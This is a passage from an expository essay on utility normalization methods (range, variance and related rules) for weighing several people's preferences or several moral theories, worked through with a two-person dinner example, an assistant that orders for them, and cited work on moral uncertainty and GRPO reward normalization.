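Range normalization depends only on a person's best and worst options. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* uses the case of Sophie, who is unsure which of two moral theories is true, to show what can go wrong. She is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. Her other 1% is in an absolutist theory, under which every act is either permissible or absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying, which utilitarianism requires and absolutism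 forbids.

Suppose the family has four people and each life saved is worth one unit on a scale of twenty billion. After range normalization, the lie gains 4/20,000,000,000, or 0.0000000002, under utilitarianism and loses 1 under absolutism. Weighting the loss by Sophie's 1% confidence in absolutism reduces it to 0.01, still about fifty million times the gain. So Sophie must not lie, and the answer would change only if her confidence in absolutism fell below about one in five billion.

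The same thing can happen with two people. Suppose a menu has a thousand dishes, and Alice sorts them into two equal classes, worth 0 and 1. Bob loves one dish, worth 1, and hates another, worth 0, and his utilities for the remaining 998 lie between 0.45 and 0.55. Bob has at most 0.1 at stake in any choice among those 998, while Alice has 1 at stake whenever two dishes fall into different classes. She wins every such dispute, and it would take more than ten people like Bob, all in agreement, to outvote her. Yet Bob may care about an ordinary dinner as much as she does, because fitting his two extremes into the same range as hers shrinks all his other preferences.

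Bob does have a strong say when his extremes come up, but this helps him little if they rarely do.

Whether Alice and Bob have an equal say also depends on how we measure it. The same work proposes measuring a person's say by how far their utility function is from the nearest constant function, which represents complete indifference. If we count only the largest deviation, an equal say means an equal range. Alice and Bob have an equal say by this measure, since the largest deviation from 0.5 is 0.5 for both. If we use ordinary straight-line distance, every option contributes, and an equal say means an equal variance.

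This disagreement comes from the condition about redundant options, which prevents people's opinions of in-between options from affecting their weights. Dhillon and Mertens's argument depends on that condition, but Bob complains that his many in-between preferences count for so little. Anyone who finds his complaint reasonable has grounds to doubt the condition.

### People with little at stake

Equal ranges also give a person with little at stake the same influence as anyone else. *Fair Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2021) mentions an example from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa in which a rich person and a poor person face gambles over $1. If the only question is who gets the dollar, range normalization gives each of them a utility of 1 for getting it and 0 for not, so their claims are equal. Defenders of the rule, such as John Isbell and Uzi Segal, reply that it does not assume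 the dollar means the same to both. They consider it fair to treat everyone's best option as equivalent, and likewise everyone's worst.

This reply is hard to accept when the stakes are very unequal. Peitler and Schlag discuss a case from Pearce about five kindergarten children. Under option x, four get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the range covers only these two options, x wins by 4 to 1. If it also covers outcomes in which each of the other children dies, one extra toy is a tiny fraction of a child's range, and y wins easily.

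Widening the range solves this problem but makes the previous one worse. The more extreme the outcomes we include, the more each person's weight in ordinary decisions depends on how they feel about outcomes that will probably never happen. If Bob dreads some remote disaster far more than Alice dreads anything, his preferences about dinner count for less.

Fleurbaey and Zuber raise a different problem, that giving everyone the same range can set priorities between people in a way that seems arbitrary. Suppose incomes run from 0 to $100,000, and let x be income in thousands. A risk-neutral person has the range-normalized utility x/100, and a risk-averse person might have √x/10. If both have the same income, an extra dollar adds more utility for the risk-averse person below $25,000 and for the risk-neutral person above it. That threshold depends on the exact shape of the two utility curves,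 so who has priority at a given income can vary from one pair of people to the next. If incomes have no upper limit, there may also be no best outcome to set at 1.

Fleurbaey and Zuber propose scaling utilities so that an extra dollar at the poverty line is worth the same to everyone. If people are risk-averse, anyone below the line then has priority over anyone above it. This policy is clear and attractive, but Fleurbaey and Zuber defend it on grounds of fairness, so it is a value judgment about λ, just as equal ranges are.

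### Exaggeration and misreporting

Normalization prevents Bob from gaining by scaling up his reported utilities. If he reports that his favorite is worth a million and a meat-free dish half a million, range normalization turns these numbers back into 1 and 0.5. But he can still gain by misreporting the shape of his utility function. Suppose Bob's favorite is now worth 0.2 to Alice, and everything else is as before.

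| Reports | Total for a meat-free dish | Total for Bob's favorite |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 |
| Bob reports 0.1 for a meat-free dish | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 |
| Alice also reports 0 for Bob's favorite | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Bob then reports 0 for a meat-free dish | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Bob's first lie raises his true utility from 0.5 to 1 and lowers Alice's from 1 to 0.2. Alice can undo this with a lie of her own. If both lie as much as they can, the two dishes tie and the assistant loses all information about how strongly either person feels.

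Unit-sum normalization makes lying even more effective. With the original utilities, Bob can report 1 for his favorite and 0 for everything else, and his favorite then wins 1 to 0.2. The same report under range normalization would only produce a tie. Alice's best reply is to put her whole total on a single meat-free dish, which makes that dish tie with Bob's favorite.

People lose more by lying when the assistant carries out the choices it learns from. To make a meat-free dish seem worth only 0.1 to him, Bob has to turn it down for a lottery with a 20% chance of his favorite and an 80% chance of the dish he dislikes. The lottery is worth 0.2 to him and the meat-free dish 0.5, so he loses 0.3 on average each time. But he still gains overall if a few bad dinners lead the assistant to order his favorite for years afterward.

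Sobel, in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, studies people who divide a stock of goods by reporting increasing, concave utility functions. The division maximizes the sum of the range-normalized reports. Sobel shows that one equilibrium is, roughly, the division that a market would produce if everyone had the same income and traded according to their true preferences. Under some conditions, every equilibrium in which people don't randomize their reports is of this kind. Doubling all of a person's utilities doesn't change what they buy with a given income, so the final division doesn't depend on a relative scale, even though the rule for combining the reports does.

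## Giving everyone the same variance

Range normalization uses only a person's best and worst options, while variance normalization uses all of them. The variance of a person's utilities over a menu of n options is the average squared distance from their mean ū:

σ² = (1/n) · Σ (u(x) − ū)².

Its square root σ is the standard deviation. Variance normalization replaces u with

u*(x) = (u(x) − ū) / σ,

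which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for everyone. Statisticians call these numbers standard scores and use them to compare quantities that have no common unit. If a person is indifferent between all the options, σ is zero and the rule leaves their utilities as they are.

In the dinner example, Alice's and Bob's utilities both average 0.5. Each of Alice's ten utilities is 0.5 away from the mean, so her standard deviation is 0.5. Two of Bob's are 0.5 away from the mean and the other eight equal it, so his variance is (0.25 + 0.25)/10 = 0.05 and his standard deviation is about 0.224.

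| Dish | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five meat-free dishes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob's favorite (meat) | −1 | 2.24 | 1.24 |
| The dish Bob dislikes (meat) | −1 | −2.24 | −3.24 |
| Each of the other three meat dishes | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The relative scale λ is now 0.5/0.224, or about 2.24. This is above 2, so the assistant orders Bob's favorite. Under range normalization, λ was 1 and the assistant ordered a meat-free dish.

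*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proposes variance normalization and two similar rules. Mean-absolute-difference normalization gives everyone the same average utility gap between two randomly chosen options. Median-deviation normalization gives everyone the same average utility gap between an option and their median option. The table compares the rules on Alice and Bob's dinner and on the earlier menu of a thousand dishes, where Alice sorts the dishes into two equal classes and Bob has extreme utilities for only two dishes. We assume his utilities for the other 998 are spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.55.

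| Rule | λ with ten dishes | λ with a thousand dishes |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 2.24 | 13.7 |
| Mean absolute difference | 2.78 | 14.2 |
| Median deviation | 5 | 19.3 |

Under range normalization, Alice won every dispute about ordinary dishes on the long menu. Under variance normalization, Bob wins when the gap between the two dishes is more than 0.073 on his original scale. If their tastes are unrelated, Alice still wins about 93% of these disputes, because Bob's two extreme dishes account for more than a third of his variance. With median-deviation normalization, she wins about 77%. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord find that such cases count against range normalization but don't clearly favor any one of the other three rules, so they look for more general arguments based on the principle that everyone should have an equal say.

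### Say as distance from indifference

The first argument builds on the earlier measure of how much say a person has, which is the distance between their normalized utility function and complete indifference. We can imagine that everyone starts out indifferent, with the same amount of credit to spend on moving away from that point. They can spend it all on one option or spread it over many.

To measure the distance, we treat a utility function on n options as a point in n-dimensional space, with one coordinate for each option. The functions that represent indifference give every option the same value c, so they form a straight line. A person's say is the distance from their point to the nearest point on this line, which depends on how we measure distance:

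- **Straight-line (Euclidean) distance.** The distance to the point c is √(Σ (u(x) − c)²), which is smallest when c is the mean. It is then √n · σ, so an equal say means an equal variance.
- **Sum of the differences.** The distance is Σ |u(x) − c|. If more options lie above c than below it, raising c reduces the sum, so the best c is the median. An equal say means an equal average deviation from the median.
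- **Largest difference.** The distance is the largest value of |u(x) − c|, which is smallest when c is halfway between the best and worst options. It is then half the range, so an equal say means an equal range.

Alice's distance is 1.58 by the first measure, 5 by the second and 0.5 by the third. Bob's is 0.71, 1 and 0.5. The ratios are the values of λ in the table.

The proof in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* equates the Euclidean distance with the standard deviation, omitting a factor of √n, where n is the number of options. This is harmless here because Alice and Bob choose from the same ten dishes, so the factor cancels. But if we computed Alice's distance over ten options and Bob's over forty, making the distances equal would leave Bob with half of Alice's standard deviation.

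The argument therefore depends on the reason for using Euclidean distance. The three measures belong to an infinite family, in which we raise each difference to a power p, add the results and take the p-th root. Sums of differences correspond to p = 1, Euclidean distance to p = 2, and the largest difference to the limit as p grows. For Alice and Bob, λ is the p-th root of 5, which is above 2 only if p is below about 2.32. So the assistant orders Bob's favorite if p is 2 and a meat-free dish if p is 3.

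Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord acknowledge that Euclidean distance is not obviously the right choice. Its advantage is that it treats every direction in the space alike, so rotating a utility function doesn't change its length. But a rotation can turn Alice's ten moderate opinions into two strong ones like Bob's. Requiring that her say stay the same after this rotation assumes much of what the argument was meant to establish.

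In a paper on voting, *Geometry on the Utility Space*, Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues (2015) look for a natural way to measure how different two people's preferences are. They consider smooth distance measures that treat all options alike. They also require that if Alice gradually comes to share Betty's preferences by the shortest path, she keeps agreeing with Betty about everything they agreed on at the start. With four or more options, only one geometry meets these conditions, apart from a change of units. It places each person's preferences on a sphere, using the same standard scores as variance normalization up to a constant factor, so the theorem may seem to support that normalization.

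However, Durand and colleagues warn against using these scores to compare one person's gains with another's. They measure the distance between two people's preferences in a space that has to exclude complete indifference. If u represents Bob's preferences, so does u/1,000, which is almost constant. His preferences alone therefore have no definite distance from indifference. The theorem is a good reason to use Euclidean geometry to measure disagreement, but it doesn't show that two people at the same Euclidean distance from indifference have an equal say.

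### Say as voting power

The second argument borrows a concept from voting theory. A voter's power is the chance of casting the deciding vote, assuming that the others are equally likely to vote in every possible way. For utilities, let S(x) be the average of everyone else's normalized utilities for option x. We treat S as random, since a fair rule should not depend on who the others happen to be. Then we give a newcomer with utility function u a small share p of the total weight, so that the group maximizes

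(1 − p)·S(x) + p·u(x).

Suppose that the newcomer prefers x to y. Their share changes the order of the two options only if y was ahead by less than p/(1 − p) · (u(x) − u(y)). If f is the probability density of a lead close to zero, this happens with a probability of about

p · f · (u(x) − u(y)).

If we divide the probability of being decisive by p and let p shrink to zero, we get the chance of being decisive per unit of weight, which is the derivative of the probability at p = 0. The newcomer can affect the choice only if one of the two options is also the group's first choice. We can consider options two at a time because the chance that three are almost tied for first place shrinks like p², so it still goes to zero after we divide by p.

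Several assumptions describe complete ignorance about the other people. The distribution of S is smooth and treats all options alike, so f is the same for every pair. It also has no gaps, so any close contest is possible. If the rule covers many menus, an option's chance of appearing on a menu does not depend on which other options appear, and a technical condition keeps the averages over menus finite.

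Under these assumptions, the newcomer's total chance of being decisive is proportional to the sum of |u(x) − u(y)| over all pairs of options. Giving everyone the same chance leads to mean-absolute-difference normalization. But a person also cares how much they gain when they are decisive. Multiplying each chance by the gain gives a total proportional to the sum of (u(x) − u(y))², which equals n²·σ². Giving everyone the same expected gain therefore leads to variance normalization.

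The ten dishes form 45 pairs. For Alice, 25 pairs have a utility gap of 1 and the rest have no gap. For Bob, one pair has a gap of 1, 16 have a gap of 0.5, and the rest have no gap. The gaps add up to 25 for Alice and 9 for Bob, so equal chances require λ = 25/9, or about 2.78. The squared gaps add up to 25 for Alice and 5 for Bob. Multiplying Bob's utilities by λ multiplies his squared gaps by λ², so equal gains require λ² = 5, or λ of about 2.24.

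Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer to count gains because a decisive vote on a pinprick matters much less than one on a million deaths. Their reason is plausible, but counting gains requires a unit. They use the normalized utilities themselves, so the same normalization sets a person's influence and is used to measure what that person gets from it. They say this does not sound like a strong constraint, but the result depends on it.

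Suppose instead that there is a true common unit and we measure gains in it. Multiplying a person's true utilities by a factor *a* raises their chance of being decisive in proportion to *a*, but doesn't change their true gain from each decision. Equal expected gains then require *a* to be inversely proportional to the person's true variance. If two people had the same tastes but one had feelings twice as strong, that person's utilities would be divided by four relative to the other's, leaving them with half the influence. The argument for equal variance therefore works best if there is no true unit, or if we have decided to ignore it.

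### What ignorance leaves out

An assistant usually knows something about what the other people want. In the dinner example, the only serious options are a meat-free dish and Bob's favorite. If we counted only these two, Alice's gap of 1 and Bob's gap of 0.5 would have to carry equal weight, so λ would be 2 and the dishes would tie. We should expect a tie when two people with an equal say disagree about one choice.

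Bob wins under variance normalization because the rule counts all 45 pairs of dishes, and he has weaker preferences than Alice in most of them. The rule therefore gives more weight to his preference for the dish he wants. This might be fair over many dinners in which different dishes compete. But at a single dinner, he wins because of pairs that he and Alice never have to choose between.

The effect can be large. Suppose Dana wants one dish out of a thousand and is indifferent among the other 999. On a scale from 0 to 1, her utilities have a standard deviation of about 0.032, so after normalization her favorite is worth 31.6 points more to her than any other dish. The gap between Alice's two classes is worth only 2 points, so Dana outvotes 15 people like Alice, even though her preference may be only a whim. Range normalization would give her no more influence than any one of them.

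The assumption that a person's share p is tiny also fits an assistant with thousands of principals better than one with two.

Stuart Armstrong mentions a result of Cotton-Barratt's that, in some circumstances, variance normalization resists strategic reports if people don't know what the others want. The voting calculation suggests why. If a person with utility function u reports v, the gaps in v determine how often they are decisive, and the gaps in u determine how much they gain when they are. Their expected gain is proportional to the sum of (v(x) − v(y)) · (u(x) − u(y)) over all pairs. Among reports with the same variance, this sum is largest when v is proportional to u, so they do best to report honestly. Under range normalization, the same person would do best to report 1 for every dish they like more than average and 0 for every dish they like less.

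People can gain by misreporting their utilities when they know which option theirs has to beat. Suppose Alice knows that Bob's favorite is the only dish that could beat the meat-free ones. She can report 1 for each meat-free dish, 0 for Bob's favorite and 0.9 for the other four. This lowers her standard deviation to 0.29, so the gap between a meat-free dish and Bob's favorite becomes 3.44 points for her, compared with 2.24 for Bob. The assistant then orders a meat-free dish.

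*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) avoids this problem by applying the rule to moral theories. Its artificial agent is unsure which theory is right, so it combines their recommendations. One scheme treats the theories as players in a game, competing for influence over the agent. If each player can choose only the scale and offset of its utilities, and cannot misstate their shape, the competition leads to a form of variance normalization under certain assumptions. The paper points out that computing what a theory recommends is easier, in principle, than getting people to reveal their real preferences.

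### Whether anyone is owed an equal say

For moral theories, the principle of equal say mainly protects against arbitrary units. In Armstrong's earlier example, total utilitarianism outweighs average utilitarianism by default. If we instead matched the two theories' stakes in worlds with 10^100 people, average utilitarianism would determine almost every real choice about population. Both results look biased, which is a reason not to let an arbitrary unit determine the outcome, but it doesn't show that every theory should have the same influence.

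Equal say is more plausible for people, but treating them fairly need not mean giving them equal influence over every menu. Suppose each of the five meat-free dishes contains nuts and none of the meat dishes do. Alice mildly prefers the meat-free dishes, and Bob has a dangerous allergy to nuts. After variance normalization, their utilities are equal and opposite, so all ten dishes tie. The other three rules in the table give the same result.

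As in the earlier case where Bob was starving, this is clearly an error only if the rule is meant to estimate the true λ. A fairness rule may dampen very strong preferences on purpose, but this one dampens a medical need as much as an outsized appetite. It would have to make an exception for needs, and the utilities alone don't show when the exception applies. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends the rule as a convention and applies it only to theories whose values are not comparable.

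Their defense is reasonable for theories, but it is hard to believe that Bob's allergy can't be compared with Alice's mild preference. We could calculate the variance over more of Bob's life than one menu, which would let him have more say over this dinner and less over others. But his total influence would still equal Alice's, even if he had much more at stake overall. Equal variance is therefore most defensible as a default when the assistant knows the shape of each person's preferences but nothing else about the stakes.

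### When the variance is infinite

With finitely many options, the variance is always finite. But a rule that covers everything that could happen to a person may have to deal with infinitely many options and utilities with no upper limit. Range normalization then fails, but variance normalization can still work if extreme values are rare enough, which MacAskill and colleagues count as an advantage. They calculate the variance by giving each option a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1.

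Suppose that Bob's utilities are 2, 4, 8 and so on without end. If each option has an eighth of the previous one's weight, his variance is about 1.56, so the rule works. If each has a quarter of the previous one's weight, his average utility is 3 but his variance is infinite, and no positive scale can reduce it to 1. If we left out utilities above some limit and then gradually raised the limit, Bob's influence would shrink toward zero because of rare outcomes that mattered enormously to him.

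Mean-absolute-difference and median-deviation normalization would still work in this case, because both need only a finite average. This advantage matters because the choice between them and variance normalization was already close. If the average is also infinite, none of the rules works.

### Armstrong's verdict and later criticism

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord tentatively conclude that variance normalization is the best method of its kind, because it is the only one that both arguments support. Armstrong judged that no method came out clearly best in their joint work. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he calls range normalization the "dumbest" method but finds that it has all the desirable formal properties on which the methods differed.

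His main worry about variance normalization is that irrelevant information can change people's influence. Suppose the assistant plans ahead for two restaurants and is equally likely to end up at either. Alice cares only about what it orders at the first, and Bob only about what it orders at the second. We normalize their expected utilities over all possible plans, giving every plan the same weight. Now suppose the second restaurant prints its menu in blue or black ink with equal probability. Nobody cares about the color, but a plan may order different dishes depending on it. Many plans now give Bob a good dish with one color and a bad dish with the other, which average out. Bob's variance over plans falls by half, so his utilities are multiplied by √2 and his influence rises by 41%. His range doesn't change, because the best and worst plans still order the best and worst dishes with either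 color.

Armstrong does not choose a method by its formal properties alone either. He finds max-mean normalization the most appealing, even though it treats mirror-image preferences unequally. His reason is that an agent's job is to improve on a random policy, and the gap between the mean and the best outcome measures how much it can improve.

*Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) raises a different objection, that following the rule can lead to a worse result according to every theory. Suppose you consider two moral theories equally likely and expect to read a new argument that will raise the probability of one of them to 60%. You will then have to choose between a safe option, worth 4 according to both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 according to the theory the argument favors and 1 according to the other.

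When there are only two options, variance normalization, like range normalization, makes the gap between them the same for both theories. You therefore follow whichever theory turns out to be more probable and take the risky option. But if the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will favor it, so this plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on average. The plan is also worth 3.4 if the second theory is true. Always taking the safe option is worth 4 according to both theories.

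A similar problem can arise for people, even without uncertainty. Suppose an assistant serves three people and must accept or reject three proposals, one at a time. Each proposal raises two people's utility by 1 and lowers the third's by 3, with a different person losing each time. If the assistant normalizes each choice separately, it accepts every proposal by two votes to one. Each person ends up with 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so all three would have been better off if it had rejected everything. We don't have to compare their utilities to see this, because each person loses on their own scale.

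Normalizing over whole plans instead of single choices would avoid the loss, but Gustafsson objects that the right choice now would then depend on options that are no longer available. If we instead normalize over all possible options, some theories without upper or lower limits, such as total utilitarianism, have no defined variance. MacAskill and colleagues propose weights that can help with that, but Gustafsson calls them ad hoc, a criticism he takes from Pivato's (2021) review of their book.

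## How the choice of options changes a normalization

Range normalization and variance normalization both set a person's scale from the spread of their utilities over a set of options. Alice's and Bob's behavior shows how much each likes each dish, but not which dishes belong in the set. An assistant could use tonight's menu, everything the kitchen can cook, or everything that might ever happen to either person. It can't avoid the choice by looking only at the two dishes in dispute. If preferences are the only evidence, we can call Alice's preference between two dishes stronger than Bob's only by comparing those dishes with other options, an argument that Dhillon and Mertens quote.

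### Duplicates and dishes that nobody orders

Suppose the kitchen runs out of two meat-free dishes and two of the meat dishes that Bob rates at 0.5. Each missing dish has an exact equivalent, for both people, among the six that remain. Alice's standard deviation is still 0.5. Bob's variance rises from 0.05 to (0.25 + 0.25)/6, or about 0.083, so his standard deviation rises to 0.289. λ therefore falls from 2.24 to 1.73 under variance normalization. That is below 2, so the assistant now orders a meat-free dish instead of Bob's favorite.

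| Rule | λ with ten dishes | λ with six dishes |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 2.24 | 1.73 |
| Mean absolute difference | 2.78 | 1.80 |
| Median deviation | 5 | 3 |

If a menu has n dishes, half of them meat-free, and Bob rates all but two at 0.5, variance normalization makes λ equal to √(n/2). Eight dishes give Bob a weight of 2, which produces a tie, and fifty give him a weight of 5. He could gain influence by persuading the kitchen to offer more dishes he doesn't care about. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* finds that range normalization is the only one of its five methods that duplicates never affect, because removing a duplicate leaves the best and worst options in place.

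One fix is to count equivalent dishes once. The menu then has four kinds of dish, and λ is 1.22. But if Alice and Bob came to slightly prefer some of the equivalent dishes to others, the assistant would have to count all ten separately again, and λ would jump back to about 2.24. Another fix is to give each option a weight. Gustafsson notes that if we split an option into two more specific versions and divide its weight between them, the variance stays the same. This doesn't help when the kitchen adds an equivalent dish with its own weight.

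Range normalization has a different weakness, because a dish nobody would order can change Bob's weight. Suppose the kitchen adds an eleventh dish, with meat, that is worth 0 to Alice and −1 to Bob on his original scale. Bob's range doubles, so λ falls from 1 to 0.5. Under variance normalization, the same dish lowers λ from 2.24 to 1.04, and Bob no longer gets the dinner he prefers. If Alice could propose dishes, she could cut Bob's weight by proposing ones he finds revolting.

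*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* demonstrates this with a trained agent that is unsure which of two moral theories is right. A trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it toward one person. A utilitarian theory counts everyone who is harmed, while a rule-based theory counts only the harm that the agent causes. The paper then adds a "doomsday" action, worth −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the rule-based one. The agent never chooses this action, but in many cases adding it makes the agent stop diverting the trolley. In a version with a single decision, where X is spread evenly between 1 and 10 and both theories are equally likely, variance normalization diverts the trolley if X is above about 6. Adding the doomsday action raises that threshold to about 32, which is beyond the range of X.

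The assistant could first delete any option if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. For Alice and Bob, this leaves only the meat-free dishes and Bob's favorite, which tie under every rule in the table. But if a third guest loved the eleventh dish, it would no longer be deleted, and this would change Bob's weight relative to Alice's.

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, explain why no set of options is the natural one. They define a common unit as a change to the situation that counts as an equal gain for everyone. For lotteries over sums of money, range normalization's common unit is a small shift of probability from the lowest prize to the highest. Suppose the prizes are $0, $50 and $100, with utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 for Alice and 0, 0.8 and 1 for Bob. Shifting probability from $0 to $100 gives λ = 1, shifting it from $0 to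 $50 gives 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63, and shifting it from $50 to $100 gives 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. All three changes are valid common units in their theory. They conclude that choosing between such units requires further economic or moral considerations, and don't claim that any of them measures what people feel.

### Normalizing each menu separately

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* calls a rule narrow if it normalizes again for each decision, over the options available at the time, and broad if it normalizes once over all decisions. A narrow rule is easy to use, since the assistant only has to know the menu in front of it. But every narrow rule can go around in circles. The published proof uses three moral theories with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The same numbers describe 100 guests who must share one of three dishes:

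| Dish | 40 guests | 30 guests | 30 guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If the menu has only A and B, the first and last groups prefer B, so B wins 70 to 30. If it has only B and C, the first two groups prefer C, so C wins 70 to 30. If it has only C and A, the last two groups prefer A, so A wins 60 to 40. The assistant therefore chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C.

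Every narrow rule the assistant could follow gives the same result. With two options, a person's utilities contain only one gap. The range equals the gap, the standard deviation is half of it, and every other measure of spread is also a fixed multiple of it. Equalizing any of these measures therefore gives the same gap to everyone who has a preference, and the choice becomes a majority vote. Voting theorists have long known that majority votes over pairs can cycle. If the assistant instead normalizes once over all three dishes, everyone keeps the scale in the table. The totals are then 90 for A, 100 for B and 110 for C, and no cycle is possible.

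Narrow rules also cancel differences in stakes. If one dinner matters ten times as much to Bob as another, dividing his utilities by their spread over each menu removes the factor of ten. Stuart Armstrong notices a similar effect in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* when moral theories are normalized separately for each possible state of the world. The theory of maximizing total welfare then gets less weight in large universes, where its stakes are highest, and more in small ones.

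Developers already use narrow rules to train language models on several rewards at once. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The menu is whatever answers the model happened to write. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains a model to improve molecules, uses a variant that subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation separately for each reward within each group. *MO-GRPO* (2025) also normalizes several objectives, so that differences in scale don't unbalance them. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two answers, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference. The better answer scores 1 and the worse one −1, whether the rewards differ by 0.01 or by 10. If two rewards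 rank the two answers in opposite orders, they cancel, even if one difference is trivial and the other huge.

### Sequences that everyone ranks lower

Cycles can cost people money. Suppose the 100 guests are about to eat C, and each change of order costs everyone a small sum that matters less to them than any difference between dishes. An assistant that considers each choice separately will switch from C to A, from A to B, and from B back to C, leaving everyone with the original dish and less money.

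Gustafsson makes a related argument about moral theories. In his example from the previous section, someone who followed whichever theory had become more probable did worse according to both. To answer the objection that the stakes in that example depended on which theory gained support, he gives a second version in which they don't. Two theories start out equally likely, and a new argument will raise one of them to, say, 60%. Independently, a fair coin decides which of two risky options you can take. One is worth 7 according to the first theory and 1 according to the second, and the other is the reverse. You can always refuse, which is worth 6 according to both.

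With two options, every narrow rule follows the likelier theory, so you take the risk whenever it favors that theory. If the first theory is true, the argument has a 60% chance of supporting it. If it does, you get 7 or 6 with equal probability, which averages 6.5. If it doesn't, you get 6 or 1, which averages 3.5. The plan is worth 0.6 × 6.5 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 5.3, and by symmetry it is worth the same if the second theory is true. Refusing every time is worth 6 in either case.

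The argument doesn't carry over directly to Alice and Bob, because it relies on the theories becoming more or less probable, and learning about the world doesn't reduce Bob's claim to be served. The changes of order and the earlier case of the three proposals raise similar problems without that assumption. But all of these cases count only against narrow rules. If plan P is worse than plan Q for everyone, then P has a lower weighted total than Q for any positive weights, so an assistant that compares whole plans using fixed weights will never choose P over Q. Gustafsson accepts the corresponding point about theories, that even an arbitrary exchange rate prevents such choices as long as it stays fixed. The argument is therefore a good reason not to recalculate λ for each menu, but it doesn't favor variance normalization over range normalization, or over an arbitrary value of λ. Gustafsson's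 objections to broad rules, mentioned in the previous section, are separate.

### A measure over all possible options

A broad rule needs a weight for each option. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord average the variance, or the range, over all the menus the decision-maker might face, weighting each menu by the probability of facing it. They reject putting every conceivable option into one set, partly because under some moral theories an option's value depends on what else is available.

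The choice of dinner can depend on those probabilities. Suppose the meat-free dishes have a total probability of 0.5, and Bob's favorite and the dish he dislikes have equal probabilities that add up to Q. Bob's standard deviation is then 0.5·√Q and Alice's is 0.5, so variance normalization makes λ equal to 1/√Q. If all ten dishes are equally likely, Q is 0.2 and λ is 2.24. If Bob's favorite and the dish he dislikes are each twice as likely, Q is 0.4 and λ is 1.58. His favorite is chosen only if Q is below 0.25.

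If Q came from the decision-maker's current beliefs about future menus, λ would change whenever new evidence changed those beliefs. The decision-maker might then have to choose one option while knowing that, after choosing it, they would wish they had chosen another. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord therefore use the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the probability distribution they would start from before seeing any evidence. This prior never changes, so neither does λ. Gustafsson finds it implausible that the right choice now should depend on probabilities someone held in the past.

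A further difficulty with several people is that their priors may differ. If Q is 0.2 under Alice's prior and 0.4 under Bob's, the two priors lead to different dinners. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply that this adds no new problem. When people disagree about probabilities, a group's preferences can't in general be both coherent and faithful to everything its members agree on, so anyone who combines preferences already has to choose one set of probabilities.

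The reply is only partly convincing. An assistant does need one set of probabilities to predict whether the kitchen will burn the fish, but it can test and improve those predictions. It can't improve a fundamental prior this way, because the point of using one is that evidence doesn't alter it. If Alice and Bob disagree about Q, the assistant can't learn from any number of dinners which of them has the right value for setting λ.

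Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also concede that people will often have little idea where an option lies among all possible options. They say their aim is to describe which choice is correct, not to offer a procedure. An assistant needs a procedure, so it would have to estimate the spread from a sample. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests that this favors variance, since a sample can easily miss the best and worst options, which determine the range. Another commenter objects that range normalization lets extremely far-fetched possibilities determine behavior. Armstrong answers that giving a dollar the same value under every theory has the opposite fault, because it depends only on small changes around the present situation.

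### Tasks that unfold over time

In a sequential task, the assistant must also decide whether to measure the spread of the rewards for single steps, the values of the actions available in each state, or the returns of whole policies. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* points out that earlier work on variance normalization didn't address this choice.

Normalizing by the rewards for single steps is a mistake, because potential shaping changes them without changing what the person would do. Suppose Carol moves between a house and a garden, starting in the house, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. She receives 1 for each step that begins in the garden. Shaping with a potential of 10 in the garden and 0 in the house changes her rewards for single steps but not what she would do.

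| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the house | 0 | 0 |
| Go from the house to the garden | 0 | 9 |
| Go from the garden to the house | 1 | −9 |
| Stay in the garden | 1 | 0 |

The original rewards describe someone who enjoys being in the garden, while the shaped rewards seem to describe someone who is delighted to enter it and miserable to leave. Both sets of rewards imply the same choices, and going to the garden and staying there has a return of 9 under both. But shaping increases the range of the rewards from 1 to 18, and their standard deviation from 0.5 to about 6.4.

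Suppose Dan receives 1 for each step that begins in the house, and an assistant that normalizes rewards by their range decides where he and Carol go together. If it uses Carol's original rewards, staying in the house and moving to the garden both have a total return of 10. If it uses her shaped rewards, it divides them by 18. Staying in the house is still worth 10, but moving to the garden is worth only 9/18 + 1 = 1.5. Carol loses because of how the learning algorithm represented her preferences, which her behavior could not have influenced.

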